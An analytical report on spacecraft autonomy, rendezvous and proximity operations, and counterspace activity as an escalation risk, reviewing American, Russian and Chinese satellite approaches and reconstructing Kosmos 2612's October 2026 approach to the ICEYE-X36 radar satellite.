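# Autonomy in Space and Counterspace Operations as an Escalation Risk

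## How do satellites move, approach one another and act on their own?

Satellite operators hand a growing share of their decisions to software. Satellites correct their own orbits, avoid debris and recover from faults with little or no human input, and engineers are extending the same methods to flying close to other spacecraft. The United States, Russia and China have built up counterspace capabilities, which are ways to disrupt, disable or destroy space systems, and all three send satellites near those of their rivals. Some of the satellites they might approach warn of nuclear attack or relay nuclear orders. If a government misread a maneuver near one of these, it might react as if far more than a satellite were at stake. The danger depends partly on what a satellite can physically do, how fast it can act, and who or what gives the order.

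Rendezvous and proximity operations (RPO) are planned maneuvers that bring one spacecraft near another and keep it there. Astronauts first did this in 1965, when Gemini 6A approached Gemini 7. *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) describes RPO, once a rare, human-supervised procedure, as becoming routine for companies as well as armed forces. Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicles, for example, dock with aging communications satellites to extend their working lives. A weapon could reach its target with the same maneuvers a repair craft uses to reach a satellite, and the two approaches would look alike for most of the journey.

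### Orbits, and what it costs to change them

In a circular orbit, altitude fixes speed, and lower satellites move faster. In low Earth orbit (LEO), which reaches up to about 2,000 km, satellites travel at 7 to 8 km/s and circle the planet in roughly 90 minutes to two hours. In geostationary orbit (GEO), about 35,800 km above the equator, they travel at about 3 km/s and take a day, so each one stays over the same place on Earth. Reesman and Wilson (2020), writing for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit adviser to the US government, point out that a satellite, unlike an aircraft, cannot speed up or slow down without changing its altitude. They add that anyone with good tracking data can predict a satellite's path unless it fires an engine.

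To leave that path, a satellite must maneuver, and the change in velocity that a maneuver produces is called delta-v. Operators closely track how much delta-v a satellite has left. Apart from a handful of refueling trials, satellites have only the propellant they launched with, and the shoebox-sized ones called CubeSats carry enough for about 100 m/s at most.

Turning the plane of an orbit, the flat surface through the Earth's center in which the satellite travels, takes an especially large delta-v because the engine has to turn the satellite's whole velocity to a new direction. The old and new velocities form two equal sides of a thin triangle and the burn is the third side, so turning the plane by an angle θ at speed v takes a delta-v of 2v·sin(θ/2). At 7.6 km/s, a typical speed in LEO, turning the plane by 1 degree takes about 133 m/s, more than a CubeSat's whole delta-v budget. Climbing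 10 km from the same orbit takes only about 5.5 m/s. Reesman and Wilson describe a 2018 launch that left a GEO satellite 17 degrees off its intended plane. Correcting the error used about 40 percent of the delta-v meant to last the satellite's lifetime.

Operators can match another satellite's orbital plane with less propellant if they are willing to wait. Two angles define an orbital plane: its tilt from the equator (the inclination) and the direction the tilted plane faces. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns that direction at a rate that depends on altitude and inclination, so an operator can put a satellite in a slightly different orbit and wait weeks or months for its plane to line up with the target's. Changing the inclination still takes propellant.

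For these reasons, a shared orbital plane is a better warning sign than a short distance, at least in LEO. Clayton Swope, speaking in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a panel at a Washington think tank, called coplanarity the developing "trip wire" there, because most satellites have no reason to share a plane with an unrelated satellite, and getting into one takes effort. Sharing a plane can be innocent, since a rideshare launch puts dozens of unrelated satellites into nearly the same one. The test doesn't work in GEO, where almost every satellite already orbits in the plane of the equator.

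### The steps of an approach

Once the orbital planes match, the approaching satellite still has to reach the right point along the orbit, which it does by drifting. A satellite slightly above its target takes longer over each lap and falls behind, while one slightly below pulls ahead. By Kepler's third law, the time for a lap grows with the 3/2 power of the orbit's radius, so a satellite in a circular orbit higher by a small height h falls behind by 3πh per lap at any altitude. A satellite 10 km above its target therefore falls behind by about 94 km per lap. That is roughly 1,400 km a day in LEO, where a satellite completes some 15 laps a day, and 94 km a day in GEO, where it completes one.

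Within limits, a larger height difference between orbits lets a satellite reach its target sooner. Reesman and Wilson give the example of a satellite at 500 km whose target is on the opposite side of the Earth. Using a higher orbit takes at least 4 hours, since a bigger burn would carry the satellite into the Van Allen radiation belts. Using a lower orbit takes about 18 hours, since a bigger burn would drop it into the atmosphere. Moving to the far side of GEO can take several days even with large burns. Commercial operators changing position there usually change their satellites' speed by a few meters per second and take up to several weeks, so a fast move is conspicuous.

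Once the drift has brought the satellite close, small burns match its orbit to the target's and stop the drift. A civil mission with a published plan illustrates the next steps. ClearSpace-1, which the European Space Agency (ESA) expects to launch in 2028, is meant to catch an old ESA microsatellite called PROBA-1 and drag it out of orbit. *Mission-Centric Requirements Analysis of Model Predictive Control in Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Maier, Cunis and Nguyen, 2026) describes the sequence. About 30 km behind PROBA-1, the spacecraft switches from navigating by its absolute position to navigating relative to its target. It approaches to within a few hundred meters along paths chosen to be safe even if it loses thrust, then circles at 50 to 100 m to inspect the target. From there it moves to a holding point 150 m away along the orbit, approaches slowly, matches the target's rotation and closes four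 robotic arms around it. The team will rehearse the sequence before each attempt, and the spacecraft will carry enough propellant for three attempts, each with one escape maneuver.

If two satellites' orbits differ slightly in shape but take exactly the same time, the satellites don't drift apart. Instead, one traces a closed ellipse around the other once per orbit, and the ellipse is twice as long as it is high. An inspector satellite, one that approaches others to observe them, can circle its target this way for a long time on very little propellant. To retreat, it only needs a small burn to start drifting again.

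*Safety in GNC systems design for In-Orbit Servicing during close proximity operations* (Comellini, Casu and colleagues, 2023) explains that ESA's guidelines for such work set two boundaries around the target. These enclose an approach zone, usually several kilometers across, and a keep-out zone of around a hundred meters. At each boundary, ground controllers or the onboard software decide whether to proceed. A "cancel" calls off an approach that is going badly but is still safe, while an "abort" puts the spacecraft on a path that will carry it clear of the target.

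An attacker can skip most of this maneuvering. The paths of two satellites at the same altitude in different planes cross at two points. To intercept a target, an attacker only has to predict its motion well enough to reach one of those points at the same time, usually at enormous relative speed. Matching the target's plane is slower and more visible, but it gives the attacker the initiative. Reesman and Wilson point out that a satellite that keeps passing its target at a seemingly safe 100 km needs only a small burn to turn a pass into an attack, so its operator can choose when to strike. The target can move away, but that uses its own delta-v and often interrupts its work, which may be all the other side wanted. The term "dogfighting", which a US general used for some recent maneuvers, is misleading. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation objected at the CSIS event that it misdescribes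 the physics and presumes a hostile intent that no outside observer has established.

### Counterspace capabilities

Satellites that approach other satellites are one part of a wider set of counterspace capabilities. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) tracks these capabilities in 13 countries across five categories.

| Category | How it works | Can the effect be reversed? |
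|---|---|---|
| Co-orbital | A weapon already in orbit maneuvers towards its target, then rams, grabs or interferes with it | Close-range jamming, yes; a collision, no |
| Direct-ascent | A missile fired from Earth carries an interceptor straight to the satellite | No, and it scatters debris |
| Electronic warfare | A transmitter drowns out a radio signal (jamming) or imitates it (spoofing) | Usually, once the transmitter stops |
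| Directed energy | Lasers or microwaves dazzle sensors or damage electronics | Dazzling, yes; burned-out parts, no |
| Cyber | Intruders attack the computers and links that run a satellite or its services | Often, unless false commands waste propellant or wreck hardware |

Missiles and co-orbital weapons, the two kinds of space weapon people most often picture, differ in how quickly they can reach a target. According to Reesman and Wilson, a missile can reach LEO in under 10 minutes and GEO in under 5 hours. A co-orbital weapon may take days or months to get into position, and anyone tracking it can see it move.

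*The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports that countries have so far used only non-destructive means in active conflicts, mostly jamming, spoofing and cyber operations. Destructive tests have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. The report also lists France, Germany, India and Japan as having started work on or shown interest in bodyguard satellites, which would stay near a valuable satellite to watch for threats or respond to them. A bodyguard that can drive off an intruder could just as well be used to approach and threaten another country's satellite.

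Elefteriu (2026), in *Embracing orbital warfare*, considers the umbrella term "counterspace operations" too imprecise for military doctrine and wants a separate name for what satellites do to control space from orbit. The criticism is fair, since the term covers both a truck-mounted jammer and a missile that shatters a satellite.

### Who or what decides on a maneuver

"Autonomous" is also a loose term. In the simplest arrangement, people on the ground write every command. The satellite may look independent because it carries out those commands hours later from a stored timetable, while out of contact with everyone, but it is still following a script. Often software monitors the situation and a person decides what to do. For example, a ground system flags a conjunction (a predicted close pass between two objects), may draft a burn to avoid it, and waits for an operator's approval.

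Onboard autonomy begins when a spacecraft acts without waiting for a command. Usually it follows rules that people set beforehand, such as firing a thruster if a sensor reading crosses a threshold. ESA's guidelines require such a rule inside the keep-out zone, where, according to Comellini and colleagues, the capability to abort must be fully autonomous, because two vehicles a few tens of meters apart may collide before an operator could step in. Onboard software would have the most latitude if it chose the goal itself, such as which object to inspect or, at the extreme, which satellite to attack.

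The European standards body, ECSS (2024), uses a similar scale in a draft revision of its rules for operating spacecraft, running from real-time ground control through pre-planned and event-driven operations to goal-oriented replanning on board. The scale has no separate level for human approval, a distinction that matters much more to a military commander than to the operator of a science probe. The draft does require that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on or off. The US Air Force began planning as early as the summer of 1980 to make its defense satellites far more autonomous by the end of that decade, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) set out levels of autonomy for that effort.

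How much authority a satellite's software has does not depend on whether it uses machine learning. A neural network may do no more than hold a satellite steady, while a few lines of ordinary code could pick a target. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers on spacecraft software trained by trial and reward. Only three reported tests in orbit, from two demonstrations, and in neither did the software choose where to go. Aboard a small satellite named InnoCube, the learned controller pointed to within 1 degree on each axis in all seven trials, while the conventional controller did so in three of seven. On the International Space Station, learned software guided a free-flying robot back to its dock on the second try, which an operator had to start because the first had triggered a safety recovery.

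Researchers have tested more ambitious uses of autonomy in simulation. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Sportelli, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation, based on the computer game Kerbal Space Program, in which a pursuer had to reach a target while evading a guard. Even there, the adaptive software only adjusted how heavily the controller weighed pursuit against safety, and a conventional optimizer with fixed thrust limits gave the commands. The published research shows few examples of learned software with much authority in orbit, though military programs do not have to publish their work.

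An outside observer usually cannot tell which of these arrangements lies behind a maneuver. Radars and telescopes show where a satellite went, but the track looks the same whether an engineer wrote the command last week, approved it a minute beforehand or learned of it afterwards. The satellite's own telemetry would settle the matter, but the reports of significant onboard actions that ECSS requires go to the operator's ground stations. Timing is sometimes a clue, since a satellite that reacts within seconds while out of reach of its ground stations probably acted on its own, but a relay link or a stored script could produce the same result.

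### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a government knows that a step will intensify or widen a confrontation and takes it anyway, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. An order to jam an enemy's military communications satellite could be a modern equivalent.

Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the side that acts does not expect the other side to see it as so serious. In 1950, American leaders discounted the chance that China would intervene in Korea. United Nations forces pushed north, and China entered the war. In orbit, one country might send an inspector satellite to photograph another country's satellite, and the other country might see the approach as preparation for an attack.

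Accidental escalation begins with something that nobody in authority intended. German bombers hit London by mistake on August 24, 1940, and British aircraft raided Berlin the next night. In space, a stuck thruster or a wrong number in a tracking file could set off a similar escalation.

Escalation caused by onboard autonomy is hard to classify as deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. When a satellite fires its engine under a preset rule, people approved the rule but nobody chose that particular burn. The escalation looks inadvertent if the rule worked as designed but the burn alarmed the owner of a nearby satellite, and accidental if a faulty sensor triggered the burn. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threats may deter a deliberate step, but they do nothing about a misunderstanding, which calls for explanation in advance, or a fault, which calls for better engineering.

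MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorization. This is a reason to doubt that a stray engine burn would start a war in peacetime. It is a weaker reason once a crisis or war is under way, when leaders may knowingly authorize the next step because they have misread a maneuver.

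## What have military satellites done near other countries' satellites?

The United States, Russia and China have all flown satellites close to those of their rivals, but none publishes a full account of its own flights, so outsiders learn about each country mostly from the others. At the CSIS event, Victoria Samson noted that American tracking companies gladly discuss Russian and Chinese maneuvers but not American ones. Much of the detail about American approaches comes from a tracking network managed by the Russian Academy of Sciences and from a 2023 Chinese paper. Tracking data give the dates and distances of approaches, but analysts rely on inference and any official statements to determine their purpose.

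### Russia

Russia launched Kosmos 2519 on June 23, 2017, and described it as a platform for various payloads. Kosmos is the name Russia gives to nearly all its military satellites. On August 23 it released a smaller satellite, Kosmos 2521, which officials said would inspect the condition of a Russian satellite. On October 30, Kosmos 2521 released another object, Kosmos 2523, at 27 m/s. The springs that push small satellites out of their carriers usually give them a speed of 1 or 2 m/s, and an inspection satellite has no obvious need to release an object at 27 m/s. According to The Space Review's *The successful development of Russia's counterspace activities in LEO and GEO*, Kosmos 2523 was probably a projectile in a weapons test. The two larger satellites approached each other several times between March and June 2018.

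Russia launched Kosmos 2542 on November 25, 2019, and on December 6 it released Kosmos 2543, which stayed within 2 km of it for three days. Kosmos 2543 then raised the high point of its orbit to 590 km, where it could observe USA 245, an American intelligence satellite. In January 2020 it came within 20 km of USA 245 several times, and US Space Command, which runs American military operations in space, voiced concern. By June it had moved to within 60 km of another Russian satellite, Kosmos 2535. On July 15 it released an object at between 140 and 186 m/s, which is more than a CubeSat can change its speed using all its propellant.

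The American and British space commands called on Russia to stop such tests. Russia's defense ministry said a small spacecraft had inspected one of the country's own satellites. The release is the best public evidence that Russia has tested a co-orbital weapon in recent years, because an inspection does not explain the object's speed. The evidence is indirect, though, since the object struck nothing and nobody outside Russia has shown what it was.

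Kosmos 2558 did less but drew a sharper response. Russia launched it on August 1, 2022, timed to enter the orbital plane of USA 326, an American imaging satellite launched that February. Its orbit periodically brought it within 60 to 70 km of USA 326 in altitude. On August 18, US Space Command condemned its "dangerous and irresponsible behavior". Yet Kosmos 2558 never settled into an orbit around or beside USA 326, so its flight barely counts as a rendezvous and proximity operation (RPO). In June 2025, Kosmos 2558 released a smaller object, which passed 58 km from USA 326 on July 19.

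American officials and independent analysts interpret this record differently. U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, lists probable orbital weapon prototypes that Russia launched in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025, the last four into orbits matching those of American national security satellites. It adds that in May 2026 Russia used a lot of fuel to move four satellites, Kosmos 2610 through 2613, close to a Western commercial radar satellite that supplies images to Ukraine. Samson (2026) concludes in *Russian Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet* that the Russian missions are mainly for military inspection and intelligence, and that no deployment of a co-orbital weapon has been confirmed. Both could be right, since a country can use the same family of satellites to watch a target now and keep the option of attacking it later.

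Since 2014, Russia's Luch satellites, which analysts also call Olymp, have moved along the GEO belt, parking beside one communications satellite for a while before moving on to another. Samson considers this consistent with signals intelligence. Parking nearby can let Luch pick up signals sent from the ground to the communications satellite, because a ground dish cannot aim them at that satellite alone. A beam 0.1 degrees wide is about 60 km across by the time it reaches GEO, and a second satellite inside it can pick up the same signal. In 2018, France's defense minister, Florence Parly, said that Luch had approached Athena-Fidus, a French-Italian military communications satellite, and called the approach espionage.

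The first Luch has stopped travelling, but Russia has sent other satellites towards GEO. In June 2025 it launched Kosmos 2589 into a long elliptical orbit that crosses GEO altitude, and Kosmos 2589 released a companion, Kosmos 2590. On July 27 the two stayed within 1 km of each other for more than four hours. In November Kosmos 2589 began to make its orbit circular, and The Space Review projected that it would reach GEO in April 2026 and give Russia its first anti-satellite capability there. The claim that Kosmos 2589 is a weapon rests largely on its resemblance to earlier Kosmos satellites.

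No public evidence shows that software aboard any of these Russian satellites chose or timed an approach. Days or weeks passed between most of the maneuvers near American satellites, so controllers had plenty of time to plan each burn. Luch's moves were even slower. Onboard navigation would have helped Kosmos 2589 and 2590 during their hours at close range, but Russia has not described how it controlled them.

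### China

In January 2022, China's Shijian-21 took hold of a dead BeiDou navigation satellite and towed it from GEO to a higher graveyard orbit. The operation matched China's description of Shijian-21 as a test of ways to reduce space debris, but it also showed that the spacecraft could grab and move a satellite that was no longer under anyone's control. The Space Force includes Shijian-21 among the Chinese "inspection and repair" systems that could also serve as weapons.

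Shijian-21 later took part in what was probably the first satellite-to-satellite refueling in GEO. According to Samson and Brett, it docked and undocked with Shijian-25 during the second half of 2025. Samson added at the CSIS event that one burn during this work used about six years' worth of fuel, which would make little sense unless the satellite could be refueled. China has not commented publicly on any of this. A commercial servicing demonstration would look much the same, though a company would probably have publicized it.

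Only Chinese satellites took part in the LEO maneuvers that an American general called "dogfighting". *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems* reports that Shiyan-24C 01, 02 and 03 made numerous close approaches to Shijian-6 05A from April through December 2024. Kari Bingen, who directs CSIS's Aerospace Security Project, described a cluster of five satellites moving together within less than 1 km, two of which came within meters of each other. The maneuvers demonstrated skill, and perhaps tactics, but threatened no other country's satellite at the time. Clayton Swope, Bingen's deputy, considers such practice less of an immediate threat than a satellite that shares a foreign satellite's orbital plane.

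China's satellites in GEO have also become more mobile. Bingen cited a study of ten years of Chinese activity there by Madeleine Chang, a former visiting fellow at CSIS, which found that 85 percent of the satellites stayed put. Some of the rest park beside one satellite after another, as Luch did, while others, such as Shiyan-12 and Shijian-23, drift around the belt without stopping. The Space Force reports that several satellites in the Shijian and TJS series have made unusually large and rapid maneuvers, which it thinks could have several military uses. *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) finds no strong public evidence that ties any of these programs to co-orbital weapons tests.

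There is just as little evidence about autonomy. Bingen said the close maneuvers in LEO were "happening autonomously", but she was explaining how far away the controllers were and offered no evidence about the software. Satellites a few meters apart would ordinarily need onboard authority to abort, for the same reason that ESA requires it inside a keep-out zone, and docking with a dead satellite probably requires onboard navigation. These are inferences from engineering practice, and China has published nothing that would confirm them for the Shiyan-24C group or for Shijian-21 and Shijian-25. There is also no public evidence that the satellites that drifted and parked in GEO used onboard autonomy to do so.

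### The United States

The United States was approaching other countries' satellites long before Luch did. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025) describes a satellite, reportedly named Prowler, that a Space Shuttle secretly released in 1990. It approached several Russian satellites in GEO to collect intelligence and used stealth technology to hide from Russian telescopes. The United States has never acknowledged the satellite and still lists it in the public catalog as a piece of a rocket.

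Later missions included both inspection and eavesdropping. Around the end of 2008, two small American satellites called MiTEx flew past DSP 23, an American early-warning satellite that had failed soon after launch. Since 2009 another satellite, PAN, has parked near a series of communications satellites, moving nine times in its first four years. According to a leaked document, its task is to collect signals bound for commercial satellites. Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024) describes its behavior and likely mission as very similar to Luch's.

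The main American inspection satellites today belong to the Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP). The first pair was launched in July 2014, and three more pairs have followed. They fly slightly above or below the GEO belt, so they drift past the satellites in it. In 2015 General John Hyten, then head of Air Force Space Command, called GSSAP's pictures "eye-watering". The program's official purpose, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program*, is to investigate satellite faults and improve surveillance "while maintaining flight safety".

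Russian and Chinese tracking data show what the pictures required. The Secure World Foundation lists 22 approaches to foreign satellites from September 2016 to January 2022, including these:

| Date | Satellite approached | Owner | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 13, 2016 | TJS-1 | China | 15 km |
| July 13, 2017 | Express AM-8 | Russia | 10 km |
| September 14, 2017 | Luch | Russia | 10 km |
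| September 21, 2017 | Paksat-1R | Pakistan | 12 km |
| September 29, 2017 | Nigcomsat-1R | Nigeria | 11 km |
| May 4, 2021 | Shijian-20 | China | 10 km |
| January 2022 | Shiyan-12 01 and 02 | China | 73 km |

Ten of the 22 approaches were within 15 km. Seven were at more than 100 km, including one at 1,141 km. More recently, GSSAP satellites have approached TJS-15, TJS-16 and TJS-17.

The Russian complaints are about how the satellites approached as well as how close they came. Some GSSAP satellites made many small burns in quick succession, which made their future positions hard to predict. Others made their closest approach while both satellites were in the Earth's shadow, where ground telescopes cannot see them. Satellites in GEO pass through the shadow only during the weeks around each equinox, which together make up about a quarter of the year. Five of the eight approaches listed between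 2016 and 2018 fell within those weeks. This is consistent with the complaint but does not prove it, because four of the five came within a single month and may have been part of one trip along the GEO belt.

In January 2022, USA 270, a GSSAP satellite, closed in on the two newly launched Shiyan-12 satellites, which responded by moving around the belt in opposite directions. One of them apparently got into position to photograph USA 270. Samson and Brett (2025), in *U.S. Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet*, report that American satellites often make such approaches without coordinating first, and find no evidence that any of them has damaged or disabled a satellite.

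Given this record, the American condemnation of Kosmos 2558 looks selective. GSSAP satellites have come several times closer to Russian military communications satellites than Kosmos 2558 came to USA 326. The United States can answer that it acknowledges the GSSAP program and has published the satellites' positions since the end of 2019, though some of the data are weeks or months old. It can also answer that no GSSAP satellite has been seen firing an object at high speed.

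As with Russian and Chinese satellites, there is no public evidence that GSSAP, Prowler, MiTEx or PAN satellites choose their own approaches. GSSAP satellites communicate through ground stations with Schriever Space Force Base in Colorado, which is consistent with close human control but does not rule out decisions by onboard software. In July 2026 the company True Anomaly described a pursuit between its Jackal-0004 satellite and Rocket Lab's Puma, part of a Space Force mission named Victus Haze. *True Anomaly Details 'Space Pursuit' in Victus Haze Mission* (Jewett, 2026) gives no evidence that the pursuit involved autonomy.

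The clearest evidence of autonomous approaches comes from demonstrations with cooperative targets. Two Japanese spacecraft launched together in November 1997, Hikoboshi and Orihime, carried out the first autonomous robotic docking, according to Secure World Foundation's *Commercial and Civil Robotic Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024). In April 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft autonomously approached an American communications satellite and bumped into it, though both apparently survived. In 2007, during a military research project called Orbital Express, two American spacecraft transferred fluid autonomously, and one captured the other with a robotic arm.

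### Why one maneuver can serve several purposes

Inspection satellites fly close to their targets because a telescope can make out finer detail at shorter range. At 10 km, a telescope with a 20 cm mirror can in principle make out details about 3 cm across, enough to study an antenna or a damaged panel. The same telescope looking up at GEO from the ground could not resolve anything smaller than about 110 m, even without atmospheric blurring. A repair company uses close-up images to plan a docking, and an intelligence agency uses them to work out what the satellite does. An attacker might use them to find the satellite's most fragile part.

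Weeden's *Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs* lists intelligence collection and offensive and defensive counterspace operations among the uses of the technology that satellite servicing companies depend on. A satellite without an arm or a docking mechanism cannot tow anything, and one without a strong transmitter would jam poorly. But any satellite that can maneuver precisely can ram another, and outsiders can rarely see clearly what equipment a military satellite carries.

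Knowing whether a satellite's owner agreed to a close approach is a more reliable way to tell repair from attack than observing the maneuver. The United Kingdom and France both carried out coordinated close approaches with the United States in 2025. The same maneuvers might have caused alarm if the satellites had belonged to rivals.

### What observers treat as warning signs

Advance notice is the easiest sign to check. An operator who announces an approach lets the other side ask questions beforehand and later compare the plan with what happened. A lack of notice proves little, though, because intelligence agencies seldom announce their work, and both Luch and GSSAP satellites have approached other satellites without notice.

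Distance alone does not show how dangerous a satellite's approach is. Chinese satellites flew within meters of one another without endangering anyone else's, while a jammer or an eavesdropper could work from tens of kilometers away. Distance is more useful for judging how much time the target's owner has to react. A satellite 10 km away leaves less time than one 100 km away, whatever its operator intends.

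How long a satellite stays near another can help to distinguish between missions. A GSSAP satellite drifting past gets a brief look, whereas a satellite that parks nearby for months is probably eavesdropping. But a long stay is also useful preparation for a surprise attack, because it keeps a potential attacker in position.

The release of an object is harder to explain as innocent, especially if the object is moving fast. Inspectors do release smaller satellites for innocent reasons, as Kosmos 2542 may have done when it released Kosmos 2543. The later release was alarming because of its speed. The United States has also been secretive about releases. The X-37B, an American robotic spaceplane, released three small satellites during a flight that began in 2017, but the US military didn't catalog them until February 2020, a day before listing them as no longer in orbit. The Secure World Foundation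 argued that this called the trustworthiness of the American catalog into question. Outside analysts depend heavily on that catalog, so omissions make it harder for them to recognize a suspicious release by any country.

### Apollo Maneuvers and the American weapons disclosure

In the first week of September 2026, US Space Command held Apollo Maneuvers, its first exercise with real spacecraft maneuvering in orbit. According to the command's *Live-fly exercise advances maneuver warfare concepts* (2026), the exercise was designed to demonstrate dynamic operations, develop doctrine and test "contested logistics" (keeping forces supplied while an enemy interferes). Spacecraft maneuvered in low, medium and geostationary orbits, and the exercise involved companies and allied forces. The command did not include onboard autonomy among its announced aims, and there is no public evidence that the exercise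 used it.

General Stephen Whiting, who leads US Space Command, argues that a satellite in a fixed, predictable orbit is easy to target. In January, he said that more maneuvering would make American operations less predictable. *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space* (Tingley, 2026) uses the word "dogfighting" for the American exercise, as a US general had for China's.

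Chinese commentators read the exercise as preparation for attack. In Phoenix's *外媒：“星球大战”已拉开帷幕* (2026), a Chinese state television piece titled in part "'Star Wars' has begun", the commentator Wei Dongxu accused the command of playing with words to hide an offensive purpose. He believed the Americans were rehearsing how to use the X-37B and "killer satellites" to monitor and damage other countries' spacecraft. The X-37B is a weak example, because as of 2025 the Secure World Foundation knew of no case of it approaching another object. In *新闻分析｜从太空实飞演习看美国太空军事化战略*, an analysis for the state news agency Xinhua, Tan (2026) argued more carefully, warning of a security dilemma in which other countries build countermeasures for the same reasons Washington gives for its own, and Washington then treats theirs as new threats.

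Wei's commentary appeared on September 14. Later that day, at a conference near Washington, Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink said that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons". The next day, General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, confirmed that its personnel operate them. Until then, American officials had spoken only of systems with potential counterspace uses. In February, The Washington Times (2026) had described the Space Force's orbital warfare capability as limited to GSSAP.

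Meink linked the announcement to deterrence, and Schiess said that the weapons can defend American forces against attacks that rely on space systems. West (2026) points out in *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* that a weapon can deter only an adversary who knows that it exists. Officials have not disclosed what the weapons are, how many there are, where they orbit, what effects they have or whether anyone has tested them. They also have not said whether the weapons are dedicated spacecraft or satellites with another job. "Space control" covers both offense and defense in American doctrine, so the term does not show which of these the weapons are for.

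Outside analysts suspect that the US weapons in orbit are jammers. Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons* bases this on the US policy of avoiding counterspace methods that create debris, which would endanger the country's own satellites. The inference is reasonable, but officials have not confirmed it.

The disclosure arguably makes movements in orbit easier to interpret. Russia and China already suspected the United States of having such weapons, as Wei's commentary illustrates, and the admission gives diplomats something definite to ask about. If Washington had also identified the satellites, or ruled out GSSAP, foreign controllers could have stopped worrying about the rest.

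The US disclosure was vague, so for now it probably makes interpretation harder. A Chinese controller who saw a GSSAP satellite 12 km from Shijian-20 in 2020 could reasonably assume that it had come to take pictures. After September 2026, the same controller would have to consider that it might carry a weapon, even if the satellite and its track were the same. Nothing public indicates that GSSAP satellites are armed, but the Space Force unit that operates them has an orbital warfare mission. American analysts learned nothing new about Russian or Chinese satellites from the disclosure, and they would face the same difficulty if Moscow or Beijing replied with an equally vague announcement.

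Large burns and sudden changes of position stand out today because most satellites lack the fuel for them. Armed forces are now putting more emphasis on maneuver. If refueling lets them make such moves routinely in order to be unpredictable, observers will learn much less from the moves about what an approaching satellite is there to do.

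## What could outsiders learn from the October 2026 approach to ICEYE-X36?

On October 18, 2026, the Russian military satellite Kosmos 2612 almost certainly came within 800 m of ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite whose operator supplies images to Ukraine. The public catalog lists both satellites' orbits, so outsiders could reconstruct the approach in detail. They know more about it than about most close approaches, but they cannot establish its purpose.

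### ICEYE, Ukraine and the maneuvers of May 2026

ICEYE, which started in Finland, has more than 70 radar satellites that can image the ground at night and through clouds. X36 weighs about 90 kg and belongs to the company's American arm. In January 2026, ICEYE announced that a customer within Ukraine's defense ministry would get wider access to its images. The company's website, quoted by David (2026) in *What's Up With That Russian Spacecraft Closing in on Finland Radar Satellite?*, advertises that ICEYE systems are "directly supporting strike planning and battlefield decisions". In *Checkmate?*, a commentary for the London defense think tank RUSI, Juliana Suess reports that by the ministry's count, 38 percent of ICEYE's data contributed directly to strikes. But ICEYE has not named the satellites that serve Ukraine, and a Ukrainian official told Novelly (2026), in *Russia nears U.S. satellite,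 raising alarm about intent*, that it was unclear whether X36 is one of them.

Russia had warned companies like ICEYE years earlier. In October 2022, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told the United Nations that such "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation", according to the space magazine Supercluster.

Russia launched Kosmos 2612 and five other satellites on April 16, 2026. In the second half of May, four of the six moved into almost the same orbital plane as X36. Kosmos 2612 used at least 117 m/s of delta-v to make the move. The tracking company COMSPOC estimated that another of the six, Kosmos 2614, passed 43 km from X36 on May 29.

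At the time, according to the Russian news outlet Meduza, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell suggested that the shared orbit might be a coincidence, because altitudes of 500 to 550 km are very popular. The popularity of an altitude doesn't explain a change of orbital plane, which takes a lot of fuel. Still, X36 had reached orbit on a rideshare launch with other satellites, so a satellite entering its plane was not necessarily targeting it. By October McDowell had changed his view. Feshchuk (2026), in *Запад обеспокоен маневрами российского военного спутника "Космос-2612"*, a report for Russian state television, cites his view that this was the first such approach between two working satellites in LEO that one of the owners had not agreed to.

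### The approach in October

*Analysis of the Cosmos 2612* (Buitrago Montenegro, 2026), a study from Colombia's National University, reconstructed the approach from public data. On September 30, Kosmos 2612 climbed to about 47 km above X36. It then fell behind by about 450 km per orbit, so X36 overtook it every six and a half days, passing 55 km away on October 5 and 54 km on October 12. Kosmos 2612 then came back down, and by October 13 it was in X36's orbit, about 454 km behind.

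It waited there for two days. On October 15 it began dropping to about 2.4 km below X36, low enough to gain roughly 23 km per lap, and by the afternoon of October 16 it was less than 5 km away. The tracking company LeoLabs gave Novelly a matching account from its own data, which put the two more than 320 km apart on October 15 and about 5 km apart the next day.

Kosmos 2612 stayed within 5 km of X36 for 41.4 hours, and within 1 km for the last 14.6 of them. Its relative speed at the closest point was about 0.08 m/s, slow enough to take three and a half hours to cover a kilometer. Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 1862 ⟷ ICEYE-X7* lists a June pass between an old Soviet satellite and another ICEYE satellite at a distance of 6.78 km and a relative speed of 15 km/s, fast enough to cover that distance in half a second. Passes like that happen by chance all the time, but chance doesn't keep two satellites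 within 5 km of each other for most of two days.

On October 18, Kosmos 2612 began to climb about 2.5 km above X36 and fell behind again. By October 20 it was about 480 km away.

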